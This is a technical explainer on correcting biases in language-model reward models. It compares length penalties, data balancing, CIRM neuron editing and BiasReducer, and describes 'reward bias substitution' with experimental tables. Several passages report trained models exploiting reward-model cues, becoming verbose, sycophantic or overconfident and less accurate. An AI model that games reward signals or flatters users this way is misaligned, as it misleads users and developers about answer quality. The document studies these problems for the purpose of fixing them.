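### Subtracting the effect or balancing the data

The main corrections differ in what they require and what can go wrong:

| Correction | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the estimated effect | An estimate of the effect and a way to measure the cue | Penalises good responses with the cue if the estimate is too high or varies by prompt |
| Balance or add training data | Preference data and retraining | Removes useful information along with the bias |
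| CIRM | Access to the model's neurons and a list of cues | Changes neurons that also carry information about quality, or changes too few to matter |
| BiasReducer | Access to the final layer, preference data and examples of each cue | Can reverse a bias instead of removing it |

The simplest correction is to subtract the estimated bias from the reward. If r is the original reward, d is the estimated effect of a cue, and z is 1 for responses with the cue and 0 otherwise, the corrected reward is r − d·z. Any error in d carries over directly to the corrected reward. If an audit estimates the length effect at 0.5 logits, but 0.3 of that comes from unmeasured quality, subtracting 0.5 turns a true bonus of 0.2 into a penalty of 0.3.

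*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* compares two length corrections on the reward model FsfairX. One subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each character in the response. The other fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts the curve's value at the response's length. In RM-Bench, the more elaborate style belongs to the better response in the Easy part and to the worse response in the Hard part.

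| FsfairX, accuracy on RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The fitted curve reversed the bias. FsfairX had been 39 points more accurate on Easy than on Hard, and afterwards it was 20 points less accurate on Easy than on Hard. Its overall accuracy did not change, so a developer looking only at that figure would have missed the reversal.

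Lamparth and colleagues used the same curve-fitting method to correct five other reward models in the best-of-64 test described earlier. An LLM judge compared each corrected model's choices with those of its uncorrected version, adjusting for length. The corrected models won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons. Two did significantly worse and two did significantly better.

Balancing the data before training stops a cue such as length from predicting which response wins. A developer can drop or reweight pairs until the longer response wins half the time, so length alone no longer helps reduce the loss. But if longer responses are often better, balancing also hides that relationship from the reward model.

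Lamparth and colleagues report that, in tests by Singhal and colleagues, balancing reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13 on the WebGPT dataset. It also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On another dataset, RLCD, accuracy fell by 6.9 points, although the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Bu and colleagues found that accuracy on WebGPT fell by only 3.2 points, but the language model they then trained won 25% of comparisons with the uncorrected version and lost 45%.

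Adding pairs can work better than balancing the existing ones. RRM adds pairs that match responses with the wrong prompts, so the reward model relies less on cues unrelated to the prompt. This raised a language model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5% and made its responses shorter, but the reward model's accuracy on reasoning tasks fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

### Editing neurons: CIRM

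Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM) changes a trained reward model without retraining it. It covers five cues: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words that also appear in the prompt. For each cue, CIRM uses 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activations at the last token have the most positive and most negative correlations with the cue. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces those neurons' activations with their median values, so they no longer vary with the cue.

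The developers searched for the best number of neurons for each cue on the same 500 examples. They changed 21,500 neurons (1.7%) in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, but only 1,900 (0.085%) in FsfairX. The larger change also reduced bias more. When the models labelled new preference data, GRM preferred the longer response in 51.7% of pairs, down from 54.9%, while FsfairX stayed at about 63%.

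The developers then trained Llama 3 8B on each set of labels. CIRM raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM's labels and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX's. The fixed length penalty raised the length-controlled rates more, to 44.5% and 44.0%, but it lowered the ordinary win rate, while CIRM raised it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* presents this as evidence that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off. But CIRM did not make FsfairX's labels less biased towards length, so reduced length bias cannot explain the gain with those labels, and CIRM's main advantage may be that it changes little.

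### Editing the final layer: BiasReducer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only w, the weights of the final layer that turns the network's internal state into a reward. Their method has three stages:

1. It trains a small network to detect seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, from natural response pairs and, for most attributes, controlled rewrites.
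2. For each attribute, it finds the direction C in which the internal state varies with that attribute, and replaces w with w − λ·(w·C / C·C)·C. It chooses the value of λ, between 0.125 and 2, that changes the rewards most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points.
3. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the rewards. It then applies up to four edits. This stage needs responses but no preference labels.

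One edit multiplies the covariance between reward and attribute in the original training data by (1 − λ). A λ of 1 therefore removes the linear relationship, while a λ of 1.5 reverses its direction and halves its size.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of retraining on five reward models. The figures are average accuracies:

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained in the style of RRM | Retrained on rewritten pairs | BiasReducer |
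|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

The first two benchmarks contain only pairs in which the style favours the wrong response. In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, people preferred the shorter response, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. These gains could therefore come from either removing a preference for length or reversing it. On this benchmark, the method chose a λ of 1.5 for length in one of the five models. The 2-point limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but it applies to the average, so accuracy could fall further on prompts where length is useful.

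The training results are more informative because they measure new responses. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with the original and edited versions of one reward model, then had an LLM judge assess 100 responses from each:

| Language model | Reward model used | Quality, out of 10 | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% |
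| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% |

The edited reward model reduced verbosity while quality stayed similar or improved. The differences in sycophancy were only four and eight responses. The judge's instructions also covered unsupported confidence, but the results tables omit it. This omission matters because a reward model corrected for length bias may well favor unsupported confidence instead.

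### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues (May 2026) call this kind of shift reward bias substitution. A correction weakens one cue's influence on the reward, and training then increases another cue that the reward model still favours. This can happen even if the reward model's bias toward the second cue does not grow.

A simplified case from their proof shows why. The features of the starting model's responses are normally distributed, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Training shifts each feature's average by the feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose length, confidence and quality each have a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, and β is 1. Longer responses tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and slightly better (+0.2), while confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

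| Change in average during training | Reward includes length | Length removed from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 |
| Confidence | −0.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Quality | 0.2 + 0 + 1 = 1.2 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |

The reward for confidence is the same in both columns. In the first column, the reward for length partly offsets it, because long responses hedge more. Correcting for length removes that offset, so confidence rises by a further 0.5 and quality ends up 0.2 lower. If long responses were more confident than short ones, the correction would reduce confidence instead.

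Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing language models trained with and without them:

| True quality | Other unwanted cues stay the same | Another unwanted cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Their main experiment is the length-penalty test described earlier, in which a small Llama model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions as its responses got shorter. They trained the model twelve times, using four random seeds at each of three penalties:

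| Penalty per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error (mismatch between confidence and accuracy) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The calibration error was 0.26 before training, about the same as after training without a penalty. Sycophancy (last row) showed no clear trend.

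The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this result as harmful substitution of confidence for length, but the experiment is better evidence that the penalty made answers less accurate than that it shifted a bias from length to confidence. It covers only one reward model, one starting model and one training dataset.

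The CIRM experiments also show signs of substitution. Training Gemma 2 on labels from GRM with a fixed length penalty cut the average response from 1,538 to 1,194 characters, but exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per response. The same penalty on FsfairX caused no such rise.

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 language model responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour these responses, although the association does not show that it would.

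The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None measured enough unwanted cues in the trained model's responses to rule out that the model had replaced one cue with another. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, counting the researchers' own re-tests.

### Testing again after a correction

A correction fitted to the audit data will usually look successful on those data, so the re-test needs new prompts. It has four parts.

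The auditor repeats the matched test and the controlled rewrites for the same cue, comparing responses within each prompt, and checks that the effect is within the chosen limit and has not changed sign. The auditor also checks the standard deviation of the rewards, because halving every reward leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β.

**Correlated cues.** The auditor estimates the effect of each correlated cue on the reward before and after the correction. For a length correction, these cues include confidence, hedging, sycophancy and formatting. Comparing the estimates can reveal a new bias in the reward model, but it would miss the substitution in the simplified case above, where the reward for confidence never changed.

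When the cue is informative, the auditor measures accuracy separately on pairs where the better response has the cue and pairs where the worse one does. A correction may raise accuracy on the second kind but lower it on the first, as the fitted curve did on FsfairX.

To compare both versions of the reward model on fresh responses, the developer uses each one for best-of-n selection and then for a short period of reinforcement learning. The developer keeps the prompts and settings the same and repeats the comparison with a second starting model. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend measuring quality with a judge whose criteria differ from the reward model's, because a judge with the same criteria could have the same fault and miss it.

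Benchmark accuracy can't replace this last test. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which the RewardBench accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results in best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning. Models with similar accuracy led to substantially different results.

If quality falls in the re-test, the developer can try a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. If quality improves at any of these strengths, the full correction was too strong. If every strength lowers quality, the cue probably carried information the reward model needed, and the developer should find a way to measure that information before trying to remove the cue again.
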